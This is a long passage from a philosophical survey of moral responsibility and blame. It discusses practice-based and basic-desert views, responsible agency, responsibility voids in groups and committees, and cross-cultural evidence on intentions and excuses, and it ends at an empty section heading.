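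This argument supports only a rule of thumb, which Ruth could set aside whenever she felt sure. Rawls's point about promises supports a stricter rule. If Daniel knows that Ruth will consider the effects of blame each time, he has a reason to persuade her that blame won't work on him. The friends can rely on one another's reactions only if nobody accepts that excuse. Predictable reactions are useful even when Ruth would have judged correctly, so there can be a forward-looking reason for a rule that allows no forward-looking exceptions. In rare cases breaking the rule will still do more good, and a strict utilitarian would then have to break it. Quigley can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the aim of producing the most good, as can anyone who thinks that results justify a practice only if it is also fair.

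Other critics say Vargas's goal is the same as Smart's. On Vargas's account, responding to moral considerations roughly means acting on them without needing a reward or threat, which sounds like the good conduct Smart wanted to encourage. If a pill or an operation could produce this responsiveness, Vargas's goal would seem to favour using it. He can answer that other moral principles rule it out, but Smart could have added the same principles.

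The critics seem to be right about the goal, but the theories still lead people to consider different things. If Ruth followed Smart, she would ask whether her anger would change Daniel's behavior, and if she followed Vargas, she would ask whether he meant any harm. Smart's theory would therefore support blaming a colleague who leaked her news by accident but would be much more careful after a scolding, while Vargas's would not.

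### Seeing through the rules

Suppose Ruth reads Vargas and is convinced. The next time she is angry with Daniel, she may reflect that people maintain the rules of blame only for their good effects, and then find it hard to believe that he deserves her anger. If everyone reasoned this way, the practice might stop producing the effects that justify it. Keeping the justification secret is not an option for anyone who agrees with Rawls that people should know the rules they live under and be able to question them.

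Quigley replies that people live with two levels of justification all the time. A baseball player may argue after a game that a machine should call balls and strikes, without doubting that the umpire called him out. Professional athletes say openly that their job is to entertain, and they still play to win. A comedian may need the money, but one who thought only about that would probably not be funny. People have also come to treat addiction and a terrible childhood as partial excuses without giving up blame.

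These examples make it believable that someone can hold both thoughts, but Ruth has more reason than the athlete to let one affect the other. An athlete who decides that the rules of his sport are arbitrary can still enjoy it, but if Ruth decides that Daniel's desert is only a matter of useful rules, she has a reason to stop hurting him. Quigley describes this conflict in the case of Robert Harris, a murderer whose callousness and horrific childhood Gary Watson wrote about. After reading about the childhood, Quigley feels both that blaming Harris depends partly on a false ideal of responsibility and that punishing him is fitting. Quigley advises accepting the tension, since only an entirely different social practice would remove it. Quigley concedes that whether a society could live this way is a sociological question, and experiments on belief in free will bear on it.

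Another worry concerns people who follow the rules of blame but care only about the effects. Cabantangan calls such a person a radical instrumentalist. Suppose the office manager scolds Daniel for exactly what he did, in proportion to the offence, because a training course taught her that this improves staff. She breaks no rule, and on Vargas's account her blame seems justified. But Daniel would probably feel that she was handling him rather than talking to him. On the game view, she, like the woman running towards the bomb, isn't really playing, and Cabantangan counts this in the view's favour. Vargas can reply that most people are sincerely angry when they blame and would be much less inclined to hold one another to account otherwise, so the practice can tolerate a few managers like this one but could not continue if everyone were like her.

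### The wrong kind of reason

Strawson complained that good effects are the wrong sort of basis for blame. The two-level view partly answers this complaint, because Ruth's reason for being angry is that Daniel betrayed her. It has more trouble answering Daniel if he admits that he broke a rule and that the rule does good, but asks why he should be the one to suffer for everybody's benefit. Replying that blame makes people better overall treats him as a means to their improvement.

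McCormick (2013), in *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, thinks that a theory like Vargas's must answer an external question, whether anything justifies taking part in the practice, and an internal one, whether the practice picks out features of people that really matter to how we should treat them. She considers justification the most serious problem for Vargas. Even if it is valuable that people become more responsive to moral considerations, it doesn't follow that we may hurt a particular person to bring this about.

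The best reply appeals to fairness as well as results. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon takes this approach to legal punishment. He thinks a penalty's social benefits can justify it, but only if the burden is fair to impose on an individual, people have a fair opportunity to avoid it, and nobody could reasonably reject the principles behind it. On the same account of blame, Ruth can give Daniel himself reasons for blaming him. He had relied on other people's discretion for years, he knew what she expected, and he could have talked about something else.

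McKenna (2019), in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, classes views that base desert on fairness or agreement as theories of non-basic desert. These views give Daniel a better answer than an appeal to results alone would, but they are open to a sceptical objection. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that Daniel would not talk about the weather, and the sceptic will say that he had no fair opportunity to do so. The defender has to argue that an opportunity is fair if the person knew the rule and was able to follow it in the ordinary sense. This disagreement is close to the old dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists.

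### Whether this is still desert

Critics also say that Vargas and others like him have changed the subject. McCormick describes two versions of this objection. McKenna doubts that responsibility has a nature independent of our idea of it, which we could discover as chemists discovered that water is H2O. He therefore thinks that someone who changes the concept is talking about something else. Pereboom allows that people could revise their conception of responsibility, but asks whether the new one would be close enough to the old to play the same role.

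McCormick thinks Vargas can answer both. He starts from the function of the concept of responsibility, which is to help people organise, coordinate and justify treating one another differently, chiefly through judgements about who deserves praise and blame. A theory that keeps this function but drops a mistaken belief about its foundation still seems to be a theory of responsibility.

The answer works for most of what Ruth and Daniel say to each other. It is less convincing for the all-knowing judge, because someone who thinks that Daniel deserves one worse afternoon after his death is not making a claim about any practice.

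Sceptics say that many ordinary practices rest on a belief in basic desert, so if nobody has basic desert, those practices rest on a mistake. In *Who's Afraid of Basic Desert?*, Madigan (2025) argues that there isn't enough reason to think this belief is as widespread as sceptics suppose, and that scepticism is a less significant challenge if it isn't. When Ruth tells a friend that Daniel deserves the silent treatment, she probably has no view about whether his desert rests on something deeper.

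A sceptic can answer that people reveal a belief in basic desert when they defend harshness while rejecting every other reason for it. When reformers argue that bad prison conditions lead to more crime, some people reply that criminals deserve them anyway. These people seem to hold that belief, and prisons do far more harm than the silent treatment. So sceptics may be right about some of the blame that matters most, even if they are wrong about most everyday blame.

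### The case for basic desert

Clarke, in *Desert of Blame*, begins with what he calls a platitude, that the blameworthy deserve blame, and argues that this is less alarming than sceptics think. Blame is first of all an attitude, and like fear, it can be fitting or unfitting. It is fitting to fear a tiger but not your own shadow, and resentment is fitting when the person is to blame. On Clarke's view, the facts that make resentment fitting also make it deserved, but calling it deserved adds that it is just. Surprise at something unexpected may be fitting, but it is neither just nor unjust. Resenting an innocent person, by contrast, does them an injustice, even if you considered the evidence carefully and never express the resentment.

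Clarke thinks people can deserve things that neither help nor harm them. His example is a student who deserves a C whether or not it affects her chances of graduating. He also thinks desert gives people a reason to blame a wrongdoer but does not require them to, because other reasons may outweigh it. So many people have done so many wrongs that it would be irrational to attend to most of them.

Clarke treats desert as basic partly because of proportion. He thinks people trying to agree on fair principles for expressing blame would reasonably prefer ones that permit harsher words for an assault than for a simple lie, and that rule out an angry tirade over one forgotten errand. This suggests to him that an idea of desert guides the agreement rather than resulting from it.

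Defenders of practice-based desert can explain some of this by the effects of penalties. Rawls points out that a legislator who wants offenders to choose the less serious of two crimes must attach a lighter penalty to it, so penalties will follow the order of seriousness. He adds that they will be as low as possible, since punishment is bad in itself. But deterrence also requires heavier penalties for wrongs that are easier to hide, as in the case of the dishonest seller. Clarke's explanation fits ordinary judgements better here, though people could have learned those judgements from the practice itself.

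McKenna defends a stronger claim than Clarke does. He thinks that openly blaming someone usually hurts them, so anyone who blames needs a good reason. If desert only made blame permissible, it would never provide such a reason, and the hurt would always count against blaming. McKenna therefore holds that it is good, apart from any further effects, for a blameworthy person to suffer the hurt that comes with blame. He limits this hurt to a proportionate, pained response to other people's anger and withdrawal. On his view, blame responds to wrongdoing as a reply responds to a remark in conversation. Clarke thinks the good lies in the justice of the blame, not in the hurt.

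Suppose Ruth confronts Daniel on the last day of his life, and nothing else will come of it. In one version her words hurt him, and in another he shrugs. Many people will think it better that they hurt. An instrumentalist can say that the first version is better because Daniel cares about having betrayed her, and that we have learned to see pain as the sign of caring. But it is hard to imagine Daniel fully grasping what he did to a friend without being pained by it, so perhaps caring and pain can't be separated. This supports the idea that he deserves to feel guilty more than it supports the idea that others should hurt him. Clarke similarly says that someone can deserve to feel guilt without deserving to have it inflicted on them.

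### What a sceptic can accept

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics think that even resentment and indignation are unjustified. Clarke hopes to persuade some of them, because on his view deserving blame does not imply that anyone ought to make the wrongdoer suffer. If people can deserve resentment without being hurt by it, a worry about harm is no reason to deny that they deserve it. A sceptic who follows Galen Strawson may reply that resenting someone already means treating them as the source of what they did, which is inaccurate if they were not.

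On another view, people without free will can deserve protest in the basic sense. When Ruth tells Daniel that he had no right to treat her like that, she stands up for her own worth, and her protest fits his act and the attitude it expressed. Both are true whether or not he was the ultimate source of his character. On this view, however, he would deserve punishment only if he had free will.

Sceptics such as Caruso and Pereboom accept some protest because of the good it can do. On this argument, Ruth has a reason to protest even to a dying man, when protesting can no longer do him or their friendship any good. But if the protest hurts Daniel as much as a reprimand would, a sceptic who thinks he does not deserve the reprimand has to explain why he deserves the protest.

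## Responsible agency

Ruth's nephew and Daniel can both give away her secrets, but only Daniel is accountable for doing so. On the practice-based view, this is because the practice gives adults a status that it does not give small children. This may seem to imply that a society could make anyone accountable by changing its rules, for instance by deciding that four-year-olds are as accountable as adults for revealing secrets.

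Most defenders of the practice-based view deny that a community can make something a responsible agent just by treating it as one. They think blame makes sense only if its target has certain abilities, just as penalising a football player makes sense only if the player can follow the rules. Vargas, McGeer and Jefferson agree that the point of the practice is to make people more responsive to moral considerations, but they disagree about which abilities that requires.

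### Three accounts of the ability

For Vargas, a responsible agent is someone who can recognise moral considerations and act on them in the circumstances at hand. He thinks surroundings can weaken these abilities, much as they can weaken performance in maths. Psychologists have found that women do worse on a maths exam when something reminds them of the stereotype that women are bad at maths, but only if the examiners present it as a test of native ability. Vargas also thinks there are several moral abilities, since noticing that a friend is upset takes different skills from working out what you owe her.

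Since these abilities come in degrees, Vargas has to say how much is enough. Because the goal of the practice is to make people sensitive to moral considerations, he holds that the right standard is the one that would do this at least as well as any other, given what people are actually like. It follows that someone can be a responsible agent in some settings and not in others. Daniel might be one at lunch with a friend but not in a setting where he cannot see what matters. There he would not need an excuse, because only responsible agents need excuses.

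McGeer, partly in work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, puts more weight on what other people contribute. They compare moral sensitivity to an immune system, which can fight the diseases it already recognises and learn to fight new ones. People respond to some moral reasons directly, and they can become sensitive to others because they care what an audience thinks of them, or would think. Suppose Daniel has never seen anything wrong with passing on news about people's jobs. If Ruth's reproach could make him see that it is wrong, he already has an indirect capacity to respond to that reason. Her reproach also strengthens this capacity by treating him as someone who can do better.

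Jefferson defines a responsible agent by this kind of influence, as anyone whose moral agency other people can develop or maintain by holding them responsible. Unlike Smart, she asks whether someone can come to understand moral reasons, not just whether they can be made to behave. Daniel may learn nothing from Ruth's blame because he doesn't respect her, but he is still responsible if he is open to the practice as a whole. Responsibility increases with the ability to be moved by moral reasons, not with how easily someone can be influenced, because otherwise children would be more responsible than adults.

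### People who don't see the problem

Holroyd compares Vargas's account with McGeer's by considering people who don't realise there is a moral question to answer. In an example from Calhoun, Bert, a philosopher writing in the later twentieth century, always uses "he" for people in general, as almost everyone around him does, and has never come across the few feminists who object. Holroyd also considers Alfred, who is drawing up a shortlist for a job. Implicit bias, of which he is unaware, makes the white men's CVs look outstanding to him, so he lists only white men and sincerely believes he has picked the best candidates.

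Vargas concludes that people are not yet responsible for acts that result from implicit bias, because too few of them know about such bias or how to counter it, and blame may make them hostile. On McGeer's account, Bert and Alfred may well be responsible, since criticism could open their eyes.

Holroyd prefers McGeer's account, partly because of evidence about the effects of criticism. In one experiment, confronting people about bias reduced the bias they later expressed. In another, blame reduced implicit bias no more than a neutral conversation did, but it didn't increase the bias either, and the people blamed expressed a stronger intention to change. She also argues that reproach and disappointment, which many philosophers think Bert deserves, would be out of place if he were not a responsible agent. Finally, almost everyone overlooks some moral consideration in almost every situation,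 so on Vargas's account people may hardly ever be responsible without qualification.

The experiments separate the two accounts less than they might seem to. Vargas's standard depends on what would best improve people, so if confronting Alfred helps, Vargas has a reason to count him as responsible. Holroyd recognizes this, but thinks it would leave little of the idea that responsibility varies with circumstances.

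McGeer's account has its own problem, because everyone Bert actually meets writes as he does, so his audience teaches him nothing. Holroyd suggests that the audience might include critics he is unlikely to meet. But with a sufficiently enlightened imaginary audience, almost anyone could learn almost anything, and a slave owner in ancient Athens would be as responsible for owning slaves as someone who did it now. Some people will accept that, but others will think the account describes what the slave owner could have become in a different society.

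Holroyd makes her conclusion easier to accept by denying that responsible agents must always be open to blame. Disappointment, or a reproach that makes allowances, may suit Bert better than blame. If so, he seems closer to being answerable than accountable.

### The gap in Vargas's theory

Vargas justifies the practice of holding people responsible by its effects on everybody, but he defines a responsible agent separately. McGeer objects that people might then be justified in blaming someone who is not a responsible agent by Vargas's own definition. For example, blaming psychopaths might do nothing for them but strengthen everyone else's commitment to moral rules.

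Vargas replies that the two will mostly coincide, because there is little point in demanding that people follow norms if they cannot regulate their conduct by moral considerations. He leaves any remaining conflict to ethics in general, since principles about responsibility are not the only ones that count.

On Jefferson's definition, the same openness to influence makes someone responsible and makes it worthwhile to hold them responsible. But she also counts the benefits to blamers and onlookers, which she admits reopens the gap between the two. For example, if a teacher scolds a boy who cannot do any better, his classmates may become more conscientious. She replies that no benefit to others can outweigh a person's right not to be blamed when they are not blameworthy. She also doubts that others would benefit morally. For example, severely autistic teenagers who cannot speak sometimes attack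 their families under stress. The families may have to restrain them, but someone who treated these teenagers as fully to blame would show a lack of compassion and a poor grasp of what moral agency requires.

Her doubt seems justified for the teenagers, but she concedes that it raises an empirical question and that psychopaths are a harder case. The argument therefore depends mainly on the right, which rests on fairness, not on the effects of blame. Vargas could accept the same right, and McGeer's gap would then matter much less.

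### Five cases

Ruth's four-year-old nephew has little idea why secrets matter. Vargas can say that the boy is not yet a responsible agent but that his parents may still be right to tell him off. On McGeer's account, telling him off treats him as slightly more capable than he is, which helps him become that capable. Jefferson thinks that a child of about this age is partly responsible and that parents hold him partly responsible. They explain more than they would to an adult and punish less, perhaps by taking away half an hour of computer games, and they often act out an anger they don't feel. When a one-year-old hits someone, they just move the hand away and say no. This picture of parenting seems accurate, and it makes exemption a matter of degree.

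If some psychopaths cannot grasp moral reasons, all three accounts exempt them. Jefferson adds that people may still call such a psychopath cruel or callous and threaten penalties to control what he does, but they can't expect him to see that he was wrong. How many psychopaths cannot grasp moral reasons is a disputed empirical question.

Suppose a man understands why lying is wrong, but he has lied all his life and nothing anyone says will change him. Vargas can count him as responsible if he is able to act on what he understands. McGeer and Jefferson seem to have to exempt him, and Vargas objects that in some such cases blame is apt even though it will do the person no good. Jefferson doubts that there are such people. She thinks anyone who commits an avoidable wrong still has some wisdom or self-control to acquire, and that other people's responses can help. Her definition also covers maintaining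 moral agency, so it includes anyone who would get worse if nobody objected.

It is also unclear what would show that the liar was able to stop. Smith, in *Gary Watson*, defends the distinction between failing to use an ability and lacking it. Roughly, someone who fails to control himself had the ability to do so if he would have succeeded in very similar situations, for instance if he had attended to something slightly different. So the liar was able to stop if he would have done so had he happened to think of his daughter, but there is little reason to think he was able to if he would have lied in every similar situation. A completely incorrigible person therefore looks rather like the psychopath, and the three accounts disagree less about such a person than they first appear to.

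These accounts differ more over whether the dead can be blameworthy. Jefferson accepts that, strictly speaking, they cannot, because nobody can influence them any more. On her account, Klaus Barbie was blameworthy until he died in 1991 and has not been since. Condemning him still makes sense, because it reaffirms people's own commitments and may deter those who care about their reputation after death. But a historian who discovers that someone betrayed his friends two centuries ago doesn't think he stopped being to blame when he died. Jefferson could avoid this result by asking whether a person was open to influence when he acted. Vargas's definition already concerns the time of the act, and McGeer's could too.

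In 1978 Robert Harris and his brother abducted two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego to get their car for a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys dead and then finished the hamburgers they had been eating. His father had beaten him throughout his childhood, and his mother had rejected him. California executed him in 1992.

Gary Watson uses Harris to raise a problem for P. F. Strawson's view. If we demand consideration from people when we blame them, blame makes sense only when they can understand the demand. In a passage that Smith quotes, Watson writes that "the boundaries of moral responsibility are the boundaries of intelligible moral address". Harris seemed beyond the reach of any moral appeal, so Strawson's view would imply that people can escape responsibility by being evil enough. Wallace (2018), in *Responsibility and the limits of good and evil*, calls this a reductio of Strawson's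 view.

The three accounts of ability offer a solution because they distinguish cruelty from incapacity. If the abuse had destroyed Harris's ability to see that other people mattered, he was exempt for the same reason as the psychopath. If he could see it and didn't care, he was responsible on Vargas's account, and on the other two as long as someone could have got through to him. It may be impossible to know which was true. Jefferson advises people to err on the side of holding others responsible, which seems sensible for reproach but much less sensible for execution.

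Smith would avoid the problem by denying that holding someone responsible must involve appealing to that person. If a rival coffee shop fails because its owner is rude and never has enough pastries, you can hold him responsible without having wanted him to do better. You might just remember how he ran the shop if he later proposes a joint business. On Smith's view, holding someone responsible for a harm means noting that they had no excuse and being ready to trust them less. Anyone can do that with Harris, whatever he could understand by the time of his trial. But this is much less than accountability, which includes being open to sanctions.

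Harris's childhood seems to matter even if he was a responsible agent. Wallace explains that sympathy for an evildoer's past can clash with blame, and that everybody's actions have some history that could prompt the same reaction. People who blame Harris might also have become like him if they had grown up as he did, which seems to weaken their standing to blame him. None of the three definitions covers this, because they concern only what a person is able to do. That may be right, since a blamer's poor standing, like Ruth's, doesn't make the wrongdoer any less blameworthy. A sceptic will say the sympathy has a simpler explanation, that Harris was not the ultimate source of what he became.

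All three accounts leave societies some freedom, for example to decide whether full accountability begins at fourteen or eighteen. But a society can't make an infant accountable by declaring that he is. On Vargas's account, the better age depends partly on what each rule would achieve.

### Outcomes that are nobody's fault

Several responsible agents can together bring about something bad for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void. In their analysis, an agent who can plan and tell right from wrong is responsible for a feature of an outcome if and only if the agent's act contributed to it and the agent had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. An act contributes to a feature if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it.

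Suppose two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each knows that the other is equally likely to go to Grand Central Station or to a café. One goes to the station and the other to the café. Either choice gave each friend an even chance of missing the other, so neither had a better alternative and neither is responsible for the missed meeting. They may be responsible for forgetting to agree on a place, but that is an earlier failure.

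A convention would remove this void. If people who lose each other generally go to the station, and each friend is 90 per cent sure that the other will go there, going to the café raises the chance of missing each other from 10 to 90 per cent. Whoever goes to the café is then responsible for the missed meeting. In cases like this, shared expectations create a responsibility that nobody had before.

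Committees can seem to produce voids as well. Suppose three managers will dismiss Daniel only if he broke a rule, the rule was clear, and dismissal would be proportionate. They vote on each question separately:

| | Broke a rule | Rule was clear | Proportionate | Own view of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
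| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The committee dismisses Daniel although every manager thinks it should not. Pettit concludes from cases like this that none of the members is responsible. Braham and van Hees disagree, because each manager could have prevented the dismissal by changing one "yes" to "no". They think it is reasonable to expect people to vote strategically. That is plausible when a committee is choosing a policy, but less so when its members have promised to answer factual questions honestly, as jurors do. In those cases, it may be true that no member is responsible.

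Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure without a dictator must allow either voids or fragmented responsibility. A dictator is someone who can bring about any outcome whatever the others do, and responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a committee is split equally between a male voting theorist, a female voting theorist and a male statistician, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of the first. Those who backed the woman are partly responsible for the appointment of a voting theorist, but not for the appointment of a man. Those who backed the statistician are responsible for the appointment of a man, but not of a voting theorist, and only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

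The theorem shows that every procedure without a dictator can produce a void or fragmentation in some circumstances, not that it often will. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, which could let managers escape blame for disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. But fragmentation makes it easier for colleagues who made a joint decision to argue afterwards about whose fault it was.

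### Blaming the group

Some philosophers would fill a responsibility void by blaming the group itself, but Braham and van Hees set that possibility aside. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a ship that sinks after taking an approved but riskier route. Its crew was trained, and its maintenance was routine but sloppy. On traditional accounts, no individual or combination of individuals is fully responsible for all the harm. *Responsibility Gaps* reports that Pettit speaks of a deficit in the moral accounting books.

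*Socializing Responsibility* (2018) argues that philosophers have been too quick to assume that every agent is a single human being. It suggests looking for responsiveness to reasons first, then asking who or what has it. In a variation on Professor Plum's story, each of the neuroscientists who manipulate him handles only a small piece of information, so neither Plum nor any one neuroscientist understands what they are bringing about. If their combined responses are still sensitive to reasons in the way responsibility requires, the whole arrangement is the agent, and other people could hold it to account, for example by breaking it up.

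Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons. On their view, a society could make an AI system a party to contracts and subject it to sanctions without first deciding whether it is conscious. But being open to sanctions would not make the system a responsible agent on Vargas's, McGeer's or Jefferson's account, because it would also have to be able to recognise and respond to moral considerations.

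Holding some organisations responsible can arguably develop in them something much like moral agency. A shipping company, for example, has procedures for reporting faults, a board that answers its critics, and policies that outlast any employee. If public blame leads it to change those procedures, and the changes survive after the staff who made them have left, then blaming the company is more than a convenient fiction. Two friends who fail to meet have no such structure, so blaming "the pair of them" could only be a way of blaming each.

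What an organised group can deserve is less clear. A company cannot feel guilt, and if it pays a fine, the loss falls on shareholders, employees or customers who may have done nothing wrong. *Socializing Responsibility* acknowledges this difficulty and suggests dissolving the group, but that does not fully solve it, because innocent people may lose their jobs. It makes sense to demand that a company explain itself, compensate its victims and change. But if accountability includes deserving to be hurt, the company itself may be answerable but not accountable.

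There may also be fewer deficits to fill than Pettit thinks. A great harm may not have to be matched by a great deal of blame, though people tend to feel that it must. A ship can sink because a dozen people were each a little careless, and each of them may deserve only a little blame.

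## Differences between societies and belief in free will

Researchers have gathered evidence on two predictions of the practice-based view. First, if the rules of blame are partly conventional, they should differ between societies, for instance in which excuses count. Second, if blame does not depend on a belief in ultimate responsibility, people who lose some of that belief should go on treating one another much as before.

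### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidents, but nearly all their participants lived in large industrial societies. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) told the same stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

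Each participant heard four stories, in which somebody hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others he did it by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants then rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and what others would think of him.

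Over the whole sample, bad intent made the odds of a rating one point harsher about five times higher. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. It also varied with the kind of wrong. Intent multiplied the odds by about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only by about 1.5 for the forbidden food.

Further stories, all about a man who hits someone, tested particular excuses. Self-defence counted in his favour in every society, as did needing to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity, or the mistaken belief that he was breaking up a real fight, largely excused him in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not at all on Yasawa. If he sincerely believed that hitting weak people is praiseworthy because it toughens them up, participants in every society judged him about as harshly as if he had no excuse.

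So some excuses seem to be shared across societies and others are local. The results for any one society on any one story are less certain, because each society had only about 32 participants, and roughly half of them heard each version. For example, the finding that intent hardly mattered to the Hadza when someone poisoned a well depends on a few dozen answers.

### Why an accident might not excuse

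Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, suggest that the more kinship organises people's lives, the less they consider mental states when making moral judgments. Where people live with their extended families, marry cousins and hold land as clans, they can't easily choose whom to deal with. They can also predict one another fairly well from family ties and shared rules, so they gain less by working out what somebody was thinking.

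Curtin and colleagues also suggest that ignoring intentions helps to keep the peace. Suppose someone from one clan kills someone from another. Both clans can see that a man is dead, but the killer's clan is sure it was an accident, the victim's clan is sure it was murder, and everybody who might judge between them belongs to one of the two clans. If everyone accepts that only the death counts, the clans can agree on a payment without settling whether the killing was intentional, which nobody can prove.

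The rule would coordinate the clans much as public verdicts coordinated Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, and some real societies appear to have adopted a similar rule for killings.

To test the link with kinship, the team asked an ethnographer at each of the ten sites, who did not know the hypothesis, to describe local practices such as cousin marriage and clan landholding. Coders combined nine of these practices into a kinship index. For each standard deviation increase in the index, the gap between judgements of intended and unintended acts was smaller by 0.53 standard deviations for theft, 0.30 for hitting and 0.22 for poisoning, with no clear difference for the forbidden food. In the hitting story, participants condemned deliberate blows about equally at every level of the index, but people in kin-based societies condemned accidental blows more harshly, which made the gap smaller.

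The pattern depends heavily on the two Western sites at one end and Yasawa at the other. The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea had one of the two highest kinship scores, and Curtin and colleagues describe them, like the Yasawans, as judging intended and unintended harm similarly. But the gap between the Sursurunga's judgments of the two kinds of harm was 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 on Yasawa and 1.35 in Los Angeles.

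Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, the rule that people answer for the harm they cause whether or not they meant it. The ethnographies had enough information for only 38 societies. Of these, 16 clearly had the rule, 10 had something like it, and 12 did not. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, for instance, even an accidental killing obliged the victim's clan to kill the killer or one of his male relatives. Societies with stronger kinship were somewhat more likely to have strict liability, but with so few cases the data are also compatible with no link.

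### Differences within a society

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that the effect of intent in the ten-society study varied about as much between stories as between societies. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that some peoples care about intentions and others don't.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring disaster on the whole community even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet the same people treat breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident, which calls for an apology and a replacement, differently from breaking it on purpose, which may lead to a village assembly and a heavier payment. Americans also switch between standards. They usually excuse accidents, but the owner of a wild animal must pay for any injury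 it causes, and a driver who didn't notice the speed limit must still pay the fine.

Many strict rules concern compensation rather than blame. If Daniel knocks Ruth's laptop off a table by accident, he may owe her a laptop without deserving her resentment. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts settle accidents and first offences with payments, to which the offender's relatives usually contribute. They send serious or repeat offenders to state courts, which require evidence of intent. An ethnographer who saw only the payments might conclude that intentions never mattered. But that mistake can't explain the answers from Yasawa, because participants there rated how bad the act was and how it would affect the man's reputation, as well as what punishment he should get.

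Societies that judge an act differently may still share the same underlying rule. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think nobody should put anything into a well without being sure it is safe. They would condemn a man who accidentally poisoned a well for being careless, as a Californian might condemn someone who left a loaded gun on a playground.

### Honour

The American philosopher Tamler Sommers draws a much stronger conclusion from cultural differences in *Relative Justice* (2012). His main evidence comes from honour cultures, which tend to develop where police and courts are weak and a family's safety depends on its reputation for responding to injuries. In these cultures, it matters more that the victim's side responds than that the response falls on the person who did the harm, or that he meant to do it. A killer's brother may be an acceptable target.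 People may also feel bound to answer for what their relatives did, an idea many Californians would find confused.

Sommers argues that every theory of responsibility rests at some point on intuitions, as Pereboom's does on the judgment about Plum and the button. If people raised in honour cultures do not share the idea that responsibility requires control, arguments like Pereboom's will not persuade them. Sommers thinks that some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone knew all the facts and reasoned well, because different social conditions give people different starting intuitions. He concludes that no single set of conditions for responsibility holds for everyone.

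This casts doubt on the judgement that a thief's brother does not deserve the thief's punishment, which may seem obvious only to people brought up under certain institutions. But a family that takes revenge on a killer's brother need not think that he deserves it. They may want to hurt the killer or warn everyone else, as an army may bomb a factory without blaming the workers. Sommers needs evidence that people in honour cultures blame the brother, and evidence about revenge doesn't settle that. Nobody has tested his claim about what would survive ideal reflection, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

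### Why variation does not prove convention

A believer in basic desert can accept all these findings. Societies have disagreed about what causes disease, and some were wrong. Likewise, if people on Yasawa condemn an honest mistake and people in Los Angeles excuse it, one group may be mistaken about what the person who made it deserves. The evidence does count against a less careful argument for basic desert, which assumes that people everywhere react as Western philosophers and their students do.

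Another explanation for differences between societies also does not rely on convention. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that everyone has the same flexible psychology, which gives intentions more or less weight depending on what can be gained by considering them. People under time pressure or mental strain judge accidents more harshly. In one American study, strong political partisans made less allowance for accidents or good reasons when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. If conditions can change one person's judgements, lasting differences in conditions might produce lasting differences between societies.

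A convention in Lewis's sense needs an alternative that would have served as well, so the rules look less conventional the more kinship explains their variation. Driving on the left is a good example of a convention partly because nobody can predict it from a country's climate or family structure. The best evidence that the rules are conventional would be neighbouring groups who live in much the same way but accept different excuses, or migrants who quickly adopt the local excuses because everybody around them expects it. The ten-society study wasn't designed to find either, though Barrett and colleagues allow that some of the differences may be accidents of history.

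The rule about the two clans is partly a convention. It suits a society organised by kinship, so it isn't arbitrary, but it keeps the peace only if each clan expects the other to follow it. If only the injured clan ignored intentions, it would look vengeful. Many rules of blame may be like this, with circumstances limiting the options and shared expectations keeping one of them in use. Whether outsiders can criticise the option a society has settled on is a separate question.

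### What people say about determinism

People in quite different countries seem to connect responsibility with freedom from determinism, at least when asked in general terms. In 2010 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described two universes to participants in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia. In the first, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. In the second, human decisions are an exception. In all four places most participants said that our universe is like the second, and that nobody in the first could be fully morally responsible.

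If most people think determinism would rule out responsibility, the practice of holding people responsible may rest on a belief that determinism is false, which seems to count against the practice-based view. But people often answer differently when they consider a particular wrongdoer. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages about a perpetrator who either could not have done otherwise or was not the ultimate source of the act. In both cases, participants still tended to hold the perpetrator responsible.

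American, European and Middle Eastern participants blamed more when the perpetrator was the ultimate source of the action. This mattered much less to Asian participants. So the idea at the centre of the sceptic's argument may be stronger in some cultures than in others. But in every region, participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see free will as incompatible with determinism. A sceptic can say that people accept the idea when they think harder.

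### Experiments that weaken the belief

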